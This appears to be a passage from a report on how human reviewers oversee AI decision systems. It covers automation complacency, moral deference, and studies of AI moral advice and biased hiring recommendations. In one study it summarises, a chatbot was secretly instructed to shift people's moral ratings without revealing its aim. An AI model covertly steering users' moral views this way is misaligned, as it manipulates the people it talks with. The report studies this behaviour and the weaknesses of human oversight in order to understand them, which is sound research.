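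This division does not hold for someone whose job is to catch an adviser's mistakes. Eleanor only has to decide what to eat, but the caseworker has to notice when the system makes a new kind of mistake. For that she needs the understanding Hills describes, because only someone who knows why a missed interview can be blameless will see that a missed letter can be too. If she has always taken the system's word, her lack of understanding also puts claimants at risk. Enoch's argument can justify her silence about a particular draft more easily than a habit of approving every draft.

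### How good AI moral advice is

Enoch's argument applies to AI only if AI gives reliable moral advice. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, tested how people judge such advice, using 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in March 2023, wrote its own reply to each dilemma after receiving one of Appiah's replies as an example of style. The dilemmas all appeared after GPT-4's release, so it is very unlikely to have learned Appiah's answers.

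The pilot study had three samples: 100 people recruited online, 69 business students at the Wharton School, and a panel of 18 experts (13 academics and 5 clergy), 17 of whom responded. Participants didn't know who had written each reply. Some rated single replies for usefulness on a seven-point scale, and GPT-4's scored 0.11 points higher than Appiah's, a difference that chance could easily produce. Others saw both replies and chose GPT-4's as the more useful in 57 percent of cases.

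The preference came mostly from the people recruited online, who chose GPT-4's reply 59.6 percent of the time. The students chose it 51.3 percent of the time and the experts 55.5 percent, and neither figure is significantly different from an even split. Only 11 experts made these choices. The pilot therefore provides fair evidence that readers found GPT-4's advice about as useful as a respected columnist's, but very little evidence that experts preferred it.

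A second study had 642 online participants. One group saw only the dilemmas and said whether they would rather have advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT. They picked the AI 27.4 percent of the time. Another group read both replies with their sources named and judged GPT-4's more useful 46.8 percent of the time. A third group read the same replies without the sources and judged GPT-4's more useful 53.7 percent of the time. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that the increase from 27.4 to 46.8 percent may come partly from the change of question, from whose advice people wanted to which reply was more useful. The second and third groups answered the same question, so their results can be compared without this problem. Naming the AI lowered people's opinion of identical advice, which did not happen when Krügel and colleagues disclosed that ChatGPT had written their trolley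 advice. People were therefore responding to something other than the quality of the advice, and if the unlabelled judgments were sound, the label made them too cautious about relying on the AI.

Advice that participants found useful may not have been correct. Readers may find advice useful because it is clear, considerate and thorough, and Meincke and colleagues note that their participants judged the wording together with the substance. On four dilemmas, people thought less of the AI after reading its advice. These tended to be less emotional problems, such as whether to move beach gear that someone had left unattended, and Appiah had said plainly what to do while GPT-4 stayed abstract. Abstract advice is seldom clearly wrong, but a drafting system in a benefits office cannot avoid clear errors by being abstract, because it has to decide whether the man is paid.

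An earlier study of GPT-4o, which Meincke and colleagues summarise, is more relevant because it asked about correctness. Participants rated the model's moral advice as more correct and more trustworthy than advice from a representative sample of people, and they also rated it above advice from The Ethicist. But the participants were laypeople who presumably counted advice as correct when they agreed with it. If most people share a moral blind spot, they will rate advice with the same blind spot highly.

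All of this concerns models that are now old. Newer ones are much more capable in general, but that does not establish how much better their moral advice is, or whether it fails in the same places. The task also differed from the case of the missed interview. People who write to an advice column describe their own problem and say what worries them, whereas in the interview case the system had to detect that a hospital letter mattered. A system that is good at discussing moral problems someone else has spotted may still fail to detect them itself.

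### Errors that fall on the same people

A correct figure for the system's overall reliability can still mislead. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 claimants have been in hospital, and that all ten of this year's unfair drafts concern them. Overall, 99 percent of the drafts are fair, but a claimant who has been in hospital has a one in five chance of an unfair one. If only five of last year's 50 unfair drafts concerned such claimants, the repair cut the overall risk of an unfair draft by 80 percent but doubled the risk for claimants who had been in hospital.

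The caseworker with the supposedly ideal threshold catches about five of the ten unfair drafts and sends back 23 sound ones. If she knew that the unfair drafts were in the 50 hospital files, she could approve the other 950 drafts and read those 50 with a much lower threshold (about 0.37 instead of 1.98). She would then catch nine or ten unfair drafts and send back about 14 sound ones, for a total of about 24 flags instead of about 28. Her trust matched the system's average reliability, but it was too low for most claimants and far too high for those with hospital files.

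A person who sees only the drafts and her own decisions will struggle to notice this, because the harm falls on a small group. An agency might also reasonably think that ten errors that always affect sick people are worse than ten that could affect anyone. If so, even the improved threshold is too high.

### Calibrated by luck

Trust can also match a system's reliability by accident. Suppose a colleague stopped reading files closely in January because he was bored, and the developer repaired the system in February. He may then flag about as many drafts as someone who learned of the repair and adjusted to it, and his reason for doing so makes no difference to that month's claimants. But if a new version brings the old errors back in the autumn, he will approve the drafts that contain them.

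Experience does not reliably correct such a person, because a risky habit can go a long time without causing harm. Gruber's *Decision Making in Avalanche Terrain* describes the problem for ski guides. A one in 20 chance of an avalanche each time someone skis a slope is far above the accepted risk, but on average people can ski that slope 19 times without incident. A guide who skied it 20 times would have about a 36 percent chance of never setting off an avalanche, and could easily conclude the slope was safe. Aerossurance recounts a similar case from the British railways in 2015. A team of track workers walked back from their site while trains were running, and nothing happened. They assumed they could do the same after lunch, and narrowly escaped being hit.

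The skier and the track workers would at least have known when their luck ran out, but the caseworker seldom hears about the unfair drafts she approves. McGrath's puzzle adds to the problem. Even if every claimant complained, someone would still have to judge which complaints were justified, and there is no moral equivalent of the map that shows where Tartu is. In practice, an office can agree on a standard and check drafts against it, but that does not show whether the standard is right.

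### What someone would have to know

The supervisor can't call the caseworker's trust calibrated without knowing the system's error rate for each kind of case that might matter, including drafts nobody flagged. This rate is hard to establish for small groups. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in 20 hospital drafts is unfair, a panel would have to check about 60 of them at random and find nothing wrong. With only 50 such claimants a year, it would have to check every file for more than a year. The panel also has to think of treating people in hospital as a separate category, because if the office's records sort claims only by type of benefit, nobody will discover that the errors fall on them.

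The supervisor must also decide how bad missed errors and false flags are, and whose losses to count. She should include harm to claimants and the time that checking takes away from other cases. She should leave out any reprimand the caseworker expects for objecting, even though it may explain the caseworker's behaviour. If the caseworker's silence makes sense only because objecting would get her into trouble, she is deferring in action, however rational that is for her.

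In work on complacency described by Aerossurance, Gemma Innes-Jones suggests asking whether a person failed to perceive a risk or perceived it and tolerated it. If a caseworker wrongly thinks the system hardly ever makes mistakes about hospital stays, figures on its error rate could correct her belief. If she knows the figures and accepts the risk, the disagreement is about how much the errors matter, and someone should ask whether the claimants who bear the risk would accept it too.

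Finally, the supervisor needs to know whether the caseworker's reliance changes with the system's error rate and with the harm an error would do. She can't learn this from one good year. If the system gets worse at some kind of case, the caseworker should start flagging more drafts of that kind, then flag fewer after a repair. If the caseworker becomes warier after every announcement about the system, whether the news is good or bad, she is reacting to the announcements rather than to the system. She should also need less evidence to question a draft that would stop somebody's entire income than one that would delay a small refund. The supervisor can look for this last pattern in existing records, provided that a panel has rechecked enough drafts of both sorts.

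A caseworker can fail this test through no fault of her own. If the agency replaces the model without telling her and never reports the results of appeals, she has nothing to respond to, and Moray and Inagaki's warning about blaming the operator for the design applies. The agency could also respond for her, by monitoring error rates and telling her each month which files to read closely. She might then be right to approve most drafts without much thought, as an airline passenger is right not to inspect the engines. But her trust would depend on the agency's monitoring, and if a budget cut ended it, she could go on approving drafts without any warning that her reason for doing so had gone.

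## Did the person look, and does the objection survive in private?

When the caseworker approves an unfair draft, her supervisor can ask two questions that can't be answered from the log: whether she looked at the file closely enough to see what was wrong, and whether she would still approve the draft if neither the agency nor her colleagues could react to her answer. The answers help distinguish lost competence, deference and warranted trust, but they also reveal two other causes. She may have been distracted, even though her judgment is as good as ever and she has no wish to defer. Or she may have read everything and approved the draft because she no longer thinks such drafts are unfair.

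### Missing an error while busy with something else

Research on whether people check automated systems comes mostly from aviation, so it applies to moral errors only by analogy. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research and concluded that people become complacent about automation when they have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention.

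Part of their evidence is the 1993 flight simulation by Parasuraman and colleagues, which Bagheri and Jamieson later repeated. Participants caught 33 percent of the engine faults the automation missed when its reliability was constant, and 82 percent when it varied. People whose only task was to watch for engine faults caught nearly all of them.

That last result makes a lack of ability an unlikely explanation for the 33 percent. Deference in action is also unlikely, since participants had no reason to keep quiet about a fault they had seen. Trust probably played a part, but earlier than it does in deference in belief, because these participants often hadn't formed a judgment about the gauge that they could give up. Steady automation seems to have led them to turn their attention elsewhere. This doesn't settle whether they looked too rarely, which by Moray's criterion depends on how often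 an ideal observer would have looked.

Eye movements support this account. Parasuraman and Manzey describe a study of air traffic controllers who had automated help spotting aircraft on conflicting courses. Controllers who missed a conflict when the automation failed had looked at the radar display less often. But looking in the right place is not enough. In another test, participants still missed failures when the automated display was in the centre of their view, where they could hardly avoid seeing it. The caseworker's software could record that she opened a file and kept it open for four minutes, but not whether she took in the hospital letter.

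Asking the caseworker would not settle it either. In a flight simulator, some pilots acted on a false automated warning of an engine fire and later remembered seeing other signs of fire that the simulator had not shown. They seem to have filled in what they expected to see. The caseworker might likewise sincerely remember reading the file and finding that it supported the draft.

In the invented example where the caseworker read only half the files, her d′ appeared to fall from 2 to about 1.3. If the software records which files she opened, the supervisor can score only those. Among them, the caseworker flagged 20 of the 25 unfair drafts and 59 of the 475 sound ones. That gives a d′ of 2, the same as last year, so she is still as good at judging the files she reads.

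This would not work if she opened every file but paid attention to only half, because all 1,000 would count as read and her d′ would stay at 1.3. The supervisor could instead take away the competing work, as the flight researchers did, and give her similar files on a morning with no queue. If she again catches four-fifths of the unfair drafts, she still has the ability. If she still catches only two-fifths when she has every reason to concentrate, inattention is a poor explanation. A good result would show only what she can do when she is trying, because people read more carefully when they know they are being tested.

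The engine-gauge experiments could understate or overstate how often a caseworker would miss an error. A gauge fault is plain to anyone who looks, but the caseworker may have to connect a date on page three with a letter on page forty, so divided attention could impair her more. But she also has more time to notice the error, because a gauge fault soon passes, while a benefits file stays on the desk until someone approves the draft. The experiments show that a capable person with no wish to defer can let an error through, but how often this happens with unfair decisions is unknown.

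Parasuraman and Manzey report complacency in experts as well as beginners, and say that simple practice does not overcome it. An experienced caseworker could therefore miss more errors each month as her queue grows, even though her understanding of fairness stays the same.

### What a private answer can show

Suppose the caseworker did look. A private answer is a judgment she gives where neither the AI nor anyone else, including her employer, can react to it. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026), a study of conformity in AI models, notes that informational influence can change what a person believes, so it may remain when she is alone, unlike normative influence.

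If the caseworker approves a draft at work but calls it unfair in private, she must have noticed the problem, judged it correctly and kept her own view, so she deferred only in what she did. If she also calls it fair in private, the supervisor learns much less, because there are several possible reasons. She may have lost the ability to see the error, or given up her view because she trusts the system, rightly or wrongly. She may never have looked at the file, or she may have come to believe that people who miss interviews should lose money.

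Even a private objection can mislead if the supervisor asks for it by handing over the file again. The caseworker may notice the letter only on this second reading, and would then seem to have hidden a disagreement when they had missed the letter the first time. It would be better to collect the private answer at the same time as the public one.

People may feel less pressure to pretend to agree with a machine than with other people. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AIs at once, summarises earlier research in which people generally felt less normative pressure from robots than from humans. That pressure can grow if a robot looks or behaves more like a person. People also followed robots less than humans in simple perceptual tasks, but they relied more on robots for information when a task was very uncertain, such as estimating emotions. If moral questions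 resemble those uncertain tasks, an AI might change many people's private answers while leading few to pretend to agree in public.

### Speaking to a group and writing it down

*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* compared spoken and written moral judgments directly. Venerina, Koch and their colleagues at a neuroscience laboratory of the Russian bank Sberbank randomly assigned 165 people to four groups, and each person judged 18 trolley-type dilemmas. In one, a firefighter can save five children only by breaking a window, which will knock another person off the sill to their death. A control group judged the dilemmas without hearing anyone else's answers.

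In the second group, each of 41 people joined a video call with six others who were working with the researchers. Everyone answered aloud in a fixed order, with the real participant third from last. The other two groups heard what they believed was an autonomous AI, but was actually a person playing recorded messages in a synthetic voice. For 41 people the AI gave only its answers, and for 42 it added a sentence or two of justification. On 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the human majority or the AI gave answers that the researchers thought went against common moral norms. After speaking, participants in all three groups entered their answer on an individual form.

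The researchers measured conformity by how far participants' answers lay from a set of reference answers, where a smaller distance meant more conformity.

| Who answered first | Average distance from the reference answers | Spoken answers that differed from the written ones |
|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 1.12 | 56.15% |
| AI that gave reasons | 1.23 | 2.6% |
| AI that gave only answers | 1.56 | 0.8% |

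The gap between the human majority and the AI that gave reasons could easily be due to chance (p = 0.60), but the AI that gave only answers influenced people significantly less than either. The last column shows that people in the video call said one thing and wrote another more than half the time. This is deference on moral questions rather than on the lengths of lines. Some of these participants told interviewers that they felt pressure and feared judgment.

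With either AI, people almost always wrote what they had said. Venerina and colleagues conclude that the bare AI left most people with their own opinions, whereas those who heard the AI's reasons "genuinely updated their moral judgements". The first conclusion fits the interviews. One person who had heard the bare AI asked, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me." Others in that group thought the AI had too little training, and one called it a soulless machine.

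Matching answers don't establish the second half, because a person who was never influenced would also say and write the same thing. The researchers had not recorded each participant's view before the AI spoke. They can still compare the two AI groups, because participants were randomly assigned to hear reasons or not. If the groups were otherwise alike, the reasons changed the average answer. But the researchers cannot tell how many people changed their minds, or whether a given participant did.

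The written form also gave some groups less privacy than others. In the video call, it hid a participant's answer from the six people whose disapproval he might fear. Participants who heard an AI had no such audience. The researchers would receive both the spoken and the written answer, so someone who went along with the AI to please them had no reason to write anything different. This gap in the evidence matters for the caseworker, because the audience she may fear is the agency, and a form that the agency collects would not hide her answer from it.

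Matching answers also don't show whether someone accepted the AI's argument or its authority. In the interviews, one participant had considered an act categorically wrong until the AI pointed out that all the people had been in the same position, and seems to have treated that as a reason. Another, asked whether the AI knew more about morality, simply said yes. The first may have changed their moral view, while the second may be deferring to the AI in what they believe. Venerina and colleagues interviewed 60 participants, kept 57 of the recordings and used them only as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how common each reaction was.

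The distance measure also has problems. The paper describes the reference answers as coming from the control group, but the human majority and the AI were supposed to contradict that group. If that were literally true, a smaller distance would mean less conformity. The researchers presumably reversed the control group's answers, but they do not say so clearly. They also do not make clear whether the distance uses spoken or written answers. This hardly matters for the two AI groups, but it matters a great deal for the human group, because if the distance uses spoken answers, the human majority may have changed far fewer minds than the AI with reasons did.

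It is also unclear which moral view the advice favoured. In describing their method, the researchers call the answers deontological, meaning that they follow moral rules such as the rule against killing. But one of the sample messages recommends an option because it "preserves more lives", and the researchers later say that the AI moved Russian participants away from their culture's usual rule-based pattern. Most of the advice was therefore probably utilitarian, meaning that it favoured whatever saved more people. Unless readers know which view the advice took on each dilemma, they can't tell by what standard the AI was wrong. Some participants counted as conforming may have given an answer that many philosophers would defend.

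The human and AI conditions also differed in more than one way. Six people gave the human answers and one machine gave the AI's, and only the AI gave reasons. Those reasons might have worked just as well if a person had given them. The "AI" was also a recording, so unlike a real chatbot, it could not answer objections. The study might therefore underestimate the influence of real systems, though participants who could question one might also find its weaknesses.

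The researchers expected disagreement to be unpleasant, so they measured participants' mood before and after the task. Negative feelings rose by a similar amount in every group, including the controls, who had nobody to disagree with. Mental effort did not differ significantly between the three groups that heard other answers. The people in the video call who often wrote something different from what they had said did not stand out on either questionnaire. An agency that surveyed its reviewers about stress could easily miss widespread private disagreement.

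### Views that outlast the conversation

Someone who only goes along with an AI should return to her own answer once she is alone and some time has passed. Two studies from 2026 checked people's moral judgments about two weeks after they had talked to a chatbot.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate eight kinds of everyday misconduct from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one case, a manager promoted a relative who performed badly. After each rating, the participant talked with a chatbot for five minutes. The chatbot discussed the misconduct in four of the cases and a harmless topic, such as whether cats or dogs are better, in the other four.

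The chatbot had secret instructions. If someone had rated the misconduct above 5, it steered the conversation towards excuses and mitigating circumstances. If the rating was below 5, it drew attention to harms and duties. It was not supposed to reveal its aim or ask anyone to change a rating. Participants rated the case again straight afterwards, and 47 of them rated it once more online, without the chatbot, 14 to 16 days later.

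Ratings moved in the direction the chatbot had pushed. Among the 26 people it had pushed towards stricter views, the average rating rose from 3.19 to 4.44 immediately and stood at 4.67 two weeks later. Among all 47 people who returned, the average rating for the cases it had tried to excuse fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and then to 6.81. Averages for the cases it had not discussed hardly changed. Fear of the experimenter's opinion is unlikely to explain this, because the experimenter did not understand Chinese, the language of the conversations, and had made this clear to participants.

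The further changes after the first session were small enough to be chance, although Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing stronger over the two weeks. A more serious problem is that the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to drift there anyway when people rate something twice, because they are partly due to chance. When the researchers checked the cases the chatbot had not discussed, they found no significant drift within the session, but ratings that had started above 5 fell significantly by the follow-up. So the immediate effect is fairly convincing, but some of what looks like lasting leniency may have happened without any persuasion.

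The undiscussed cases also differ from the others in that nobody spent five minutes thinking about them. People might revise a first impression after thinking about a case for that long, with or without an AI. A better comparison would have been a chatbot that discussed the misconduct without taking a side.

Participants found the persuasive chatbot and the harmless one about equally convincing and likeable. The researchers infer that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them, but the study did not ask about this. Someone can notice an argument's purpose and still find it no more convincing than a chat about pets. The chatbot also had little consistent effect on how severely participants wanted to punish the wrongdoers. Likewise, a caseworker whose views shifted by half a point might call an unfair draft slightly less unfair and still send it back. The shift would mainly affect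 her decisions on drafts that were already near her threshold for sending back.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) guarded better against drift in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*. They gave 124 people the same 20 dilemmas three times. The first time, participants answered alone. A week later, each participant was randomly assigned one of two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and discussed each dilemma with it before answering. One version argued from moral rules and the other from the best overall outcome. Two weeks after that, participants answered alone again.

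The researchers estimated separately how far each person followed rules and how far she followed outcomes. In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act would bring a greater benefit, so the two ways of thinking disagree. In the other half it would not, so both reject the act. Let a be the share of acts a person rejects when the harm brings no greater benefit, and b the share she rejects when it does. Her two scores are

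outcome score = a − b

rule score = b ÷ (1 − outcome score)

Someone who rejects nine of the ten pointless harms and five of the ten beneficial ones has an outcome score of 0.4 and a rule score of 0.83. If she came to care more about outcomes, she might still reject nine pointless harms but only three beneficial ones, and her outcome score would rise to 0.6. If instead she lost the ability to judge and answered at random, she would reject about half of each kind. Her outcome score would drop to 0 and her rule score to 0.5.

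Neither chatbot produced that pattern. The one that argued from rules raised people's rule scores and left their outcome scores about the same, and the one that argued from outcomes did the reverse. Participants could still tell pointless harm from harm with a purpose, but they weighed the purpose differently. This is good evidence that their moral views changed rather than that they lost moral competence, at least in hypothetical dilemmas.

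The change partly faded. Right after the conversations, the two groups' rule scores differed by 0.90 standard deviations, and two weeks later by 0.53. The difference in outcome scores fell from 0.98 to 0.73. Lyu and colleagues call this slight decay, which seems generous given that the difference in rule scores shrank by about two-fifths. The first study had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show exactly how much each version changed people's scores compared with using no chatbot. But answering the same questions three times cannot by itself explain the difference between the groups.

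The researchers take the lasting difference as a sign that people adopted the arguments instead of complying outwardly. Because participants answered alone after two weeks, the difference is evidence against deference in action, but it is weaker evidence against deference in belief. Participants saw the same 20 dilemmas each time, and someone who remembered that the chatbot had approved of breaking the window might repeat its verdict because she trusted it.

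A second experiment with 274 Americans came closer to separating the two. After the dilemmas, participants considered 11 proposed policies that the chatbot had not been asked to discuss, including mandatory vaccination and legal assisted dying. The researchers estimated that the version arguing from rules strengthened people's attachment to rules, which made them less willing to vote for each of the 11 policies. They found no such effect for the version arguing from outcomes. A person who only trusted the chatbot's verdicts would have had no verdict to repeat on vaccination. However, the estimate depends on a statistical model of how attachment to rules affected willingness to vote for the policies. Participants also judged the policies right after the dilemmas, so the experiment does not show that the effect lasted.

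### A changed view that looks like something else

Suppose the benefits system gives a reason with every draft, and for a year those reasons have mainly been about equal treatment. The caseworker used to think nobody should lose support over something they could not help. She now thinks the office should apply its deadlines to everyone, because exceptions favour claimants who know how to ask for them. She reads the file of the man in hospital, sees the letter and understands what losing the money will mean for him. She approves the draft because she thinks it is right.

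She has not lost moral competence, since she notices the relevant facts and can explain why someone else would object. She is not deferring either, because the judgment is her own, even if the system's reasons led her to it. Her decision also has little to do with trust in the system, since she would decide the same way if she knew it had a poor record.

However, the caseworker could look exactly like someone who has lost competence in the supervisor's figures. Suppose 30 of the 50 drafts the panel counts as unfair penalise people for missed appointments they could not help. The caseworker now considers these 30 sound and flags about four of them, the same share as of any other drafts she considers sound. She still catches 16 of the other 20 unfair drafts. By the panel's standard, she has 20 hits out of 50, 117 false flags and a d′ of about 0.9, the same as the caseworker with lost competence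 in the earlier table. If the supervisor rescored the drafts by the caseworker's new standard, the caseworker would have 16 hits out of 20 and 121 false flags among the other 980 drafts. Her d′ would be 2, as high as before.

An interview could lead to a different mistake. If asked in private about the man in hospital, she would defend the draft and might repeat the system's reasons almost word for word. A supervisor who knew that she used to correct such drafts could easily conclude that she had given up her own judgment because she trusted the machine. She would raise no objection through an anonymous channel, because she has none. Warning her that the system makes mistakes would not restore her old view either, because she does not hold the new one on the system's authority.

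The supervisor could help to reveal the difference by asking her to sort the files as she would have done a year ago. She should still put the man in hospital among the unfair cases, which a caseworker who had lost the ability to recognise such unfairness could not do. This task would not rule out deference in belief, because a person who defers may also remember how she used to judge.

Drafts that go against her new view would be better evidence. If the developer changed the system to excuse missed interviews, a caseworker who defers would approve those drafts as readily as the old ones, but a caseworker who now believes in strict deadlines would start sending them back, including the draft that lets the man in hospital keep his payments.

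## By what standard was the AI wrong? Evidence from discriminatory hiring advice

The caseworker who now believes in strict deadlines seems to have lost her moral competence by the panel's standard, but not by her own. The supervisor therefore can't explain her silence without first deciding what counts as an error, because otherwise a missed error can't be told apart from a reasonable disagreement. A person can only overlook an error, or notice it and defer, if the draft was wrong. The system's error rate also depends on what counts as wrong.

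### Four ways to decide that an output is wrong

The least controversial way is to use cases that nearly everyone would condemn, such as a draft that stops a woman's payments because of her religion. A reviewer who approves it can hardly say that reasonable people differ. Such cases make good planted errors, which are outputs known to be wrong that an agency inserts among real ones to see how many its reviewers catch. But they are so easy that a caseworker could catch all of them and still miss the hospital letter, so a perfect score shows only that her ability has not collapsed.

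An AI's advice can also be judged wrong because it breaks a stated rule or law. The supervisor can see that a draft used a forbidden factor without having an opinion about fairness. But a decision can be lawful and still unfair, and a rule may require less than people assume. *BiasLab* (2026) notes that New York City bars employers from using automated tools to hire or promote people unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias and the audit is public. The law requires an audit but not a particular result, so an employer could comply while using a tool that disadvantages women. The European Union's AI Act is more ambitious. According to *Better together*, an article on fairness under the Act, human oversight is primarily meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. But someone still has to interpret those rights before anyone can identify a breach.

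A panel can judge cases that no rule covers. It should include people with different experiences, such as former claimants, because a panel of officials may miss the same things as the reviewer. The size of its majority matters. If nine of ten members call a draft unfair, a caseworker who approved it probably missed something, but if only six do, four members agree with her. Courts may have to rely on this standard, since *Automation Bias in the AI Act* concludes that expert testimony is for now the only viable way to prove that automation has biased an overseer.

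Even a very good panel can make a reviewer look worse than she is. Suppose that, in last year's invented figures, the panel recognises all 50 unfair drafts but also wrongly condemns 2 percent of the sound ones, which is 19 drafts. The caseworker flags 40 of the 50 unfair drafts but only about two of the 19, because they look no worse to her than any other sound draft. Her apparent hit rate falls from 80 to 61 percent, and her calculated d′ falls from 2 to about 1.4. The drop is this large because unfair drafts are rare, so the 19 mistakes make up more than a quarter of the 69 drafts the panel condemns.

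The supervisor could instead compare the caseworker's current judgments with her earlier ones. If the caseworker used to send back drafts like the one about the missed interview and now approves them, the supervisor can tell that her judgment has changed without relying on anyone else's moral standard. The study of military cadets used this method when it recorded each cadet's choice before the advice. But a change does not show that the AI was wrong, because the earlier judgment may have been mistaken and the AI may have given a good reason to drop it. The method also does not work for the newcomer, who has no earlier judgments to compare.

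It helps to combine two standards, the written rules and the caseworker's own past judgment. If a draft breaks a rule and she would have sent it back last year, it is hard to explain her approval now as a disagreement about fairness, unless her view of the rule has also changed.

### What tests of moral ability measure

The supervisor can use a standard to identify the wrong drafts, but also needs to know whether the caseworker can recognise them. Psychologists have tests of moral ability, most of them decades older than AI drafting systems. These tests differ in how much help they give the person taking them.

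James Rest's Defining Issues Test presents dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his dying wife. For each dilemma, people rate twelve considerations and then rank the four most important. The ranks are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. The main score is the percentage of points that go to considerations about principles a whole society could justify, rather than self-interest or maintaining laws and customs. A person who ranks considerations about such principles first and third scores 6 out of 10, or 60 percent, on that dilemma.

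This would probably not detect that someone had lost the ability to notice errors, because the test supplies the considerations. A caseworker who would never have spotted the hospital letter might still rank "the claimant was in hospital" first if she saw it on a list. The score could also fall when no ability has been lost. Someone who has come to believe in strict deadlines might give more weight to upholding rules, and so score lower, even though she applies her new view faultlessly. A minor feature of the test is more useful here, as at least a crude check on whether someone is swayed by impressive wording. A few of the considerations sound lofty but mean nothing, and researchers set aside the answers of people who rank too many of them highly.

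The psychologist Georg Lind designed the Moral Competence Test to measure moral ability separately from moral opinion. People read about workers who break into an office for evidence against their managers, and about a doctor who helps a dying woman end her life, then rate arguments for and against each act from −4 to +4. The score, C, is the percentage of the variation in a person's ratings explained by the arguments' moral quality, as Lind's theory ranks it.

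Suppose someone who approves of the break-in rates four arguments. She gives +4 to a good argument for it and 0 to a bad one, and gives 0 to a good argument against it and −4 to a bad one. Half the variation in her ratings comes from the quality of the arguments and half from the side they take, so C is 50. If she had rated them only by side, C would be 0.

A caseworker who reads drafts with reasons attached needs to tell good reasons from bad ones, because a draft may defend an unfair decision with a poor argument that suits the office. A falling C score could show that she no longer does this. But the test, like the drafts, includes the arguments, so it would not show whether she notices when an argument is needed.

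Tests of ethical sensitivity measure whether people notice an ethical problem without being told what it is. In the dental version, students listen to a recorded conversation between a dentist and a patient, then respond as if they were the dentist. Trained raters score a transcript of the response for whether the student recognised what was special about the patient's situation and what duties the dentist had to him. Of the three kinds of test, only this one could detect a loss of the ability to notice ethical problems. But its scoring key is based on a panel's judgment, and each profession needs its own version of the test.

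None of the three puts the error in fluent text written by an AI. Someone may notice a problem in raw evidence but miss it in a well-written summary that makes the decision sound settled, and a test without AI text would still give that person a good score. To detect this weakness, researchers could give comparable caseworkers the same file in three forms: alone, with a clumsy draft that reaches an unfair decision, or with a polished draft that reaches the same decision. If people miss the problem in all three, they have trouble noticing it at all. If they miss it with either draft but not with the file alone, having a ready-made answer may stop them from looking. If they miss it only with the polished draft, its fluency is misleading them.

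### A firmer standard, with a catch

Hiring has a firmer moral standard than trolley dilemmas do. Candidates with equal qualifications should have equal chances whatever their race or sex. Most people accept this standard, and it broadly matches the law.

However, the standard usually applies to a pattern of decisions. If an employer has one job and two equally good candidates, one has to be rejected, and that rejection alone is no evidence of discrimination. A reviewer who sees only a few recommendations may therefore find none that she could fairly call an error, even when the system that produced them is badly biased.

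### When people copy a biased recommender

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, analysed data from 528 of the 575 people they recruited online in the United States. Each participant screened applicants for four jobs, with four minutes to choose three of five male candidates to interview for each job. Four of the candidates were qualified, two of them White and two from one other racial group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and the fifth was plainly unqualified. Reviewers had previously rated the work histories, and Wilson and colleagues gave the qualified candidates the four most similar ones so that race was the main difference between them.

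The first job came without AI advice. For the other three, participants saw a tick or a cross beside each candidate, supposedly from an AI, but the researchers had set how often the recommendations favoured each group. One set of recommendations was balanced, and another was moderately biased, at rates based on tests of real language models. The third recommended every candidate from one group and none from the other. The bias matched common stereotypes for some participants and reversed them for others.

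Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other. Wilson and colleagues therefore measured how often most of the people chosen were White. These are the results for high-status jobs such as construction manager or nurse practitioner, averaged over the three racial comparisons.

| AI recommendations | AI favoured White candidates | Participants favoured White candidates |
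|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Only White candidates recommended | 100% | 90% |
| No White candidates recommended | 0% | 9% |

When the AI recommended only White candidates, each of them had about a 95 percent chance of an interview, and each of the others had about 55 percent. Without advice, everyone's chance was about 75 percent. The 90 percent figure doesn't mean that White candidates took 90 percent of the places, because at least one place always went to the other group, but the difference in chances is still a large injustice to people with equally good records.

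Participants' own prejudice is unlikely to have produced the result, because they treated the groups about equally when they chose without AI, at least for high-status jobs. For low-status jobs they favoured White candidates 41 percent of the time, which was not significantly different from their choices with balanced advice. They also followed the AI when it reversed the stereotypes. Deskilling is an even less likely explanation, because the session took only about 25 minutes.

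However, equal treatment without advice does not prove that participants could recognise discrimination. Someone who chose among the qualified candidates by coin toss would also have treated the groups equally. Wilson and colleagues measured what people chose when alone, but not whether they could spot racial bias in someone else's choices, and some may have lacked that ability from the start.

Participants also had little evidence that the AI was biased. An unbiased AI that picked two of the four qualified candidates at random would pick both White candidates one time in six. Each participant saw the extreme bias for a single job, so even a perceptive reviewer could have taken it for chance. Using the AI to break a tie between equally good candidates was also fairly sensible, and it did not lower the quality of the candidates chosen. The harm appears only when many reviewers do the same.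 Warranted trust therefore explains each participant's choices better than the overall result suggests.

Inattention is another possibility. The researchers removed the 345 of 2,300 trials in which participants chose the unqualified candidate, but this check would not catch everyone who ignored the résumés. With the extreme recommendations, a participant who took the two candidates with ticks and picked a third candidate at random would avoid the unqualified one two times in three.

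Deference in action is harder to fit to the study. Participants had no employer or colleagues to fear, and Wilson and colleagues described no penalty for ignoring the advice. Participants were told that the researchers had developed the AI, though, so a few may have followed it out of politeness. Deference in belief fits better, because a participant who could not decide between two good candidates might assume that the AI had found a difference.

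The researchers have described the result in ways that point to different causes. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* says that people cannot adequately identify and mitigate AI bias, which sounds like a lack of ability. HR Dive reports Wilson's remark that people were perfectly willing to accept the bias unless it was obvious, which sounds more like deference. The experiment shows that people failed to correct the bias, but it can't show whether they identified it, because the questionnaire asked about the quality and importance of the AI's recommendations and never asked whether the advice seemed biased.

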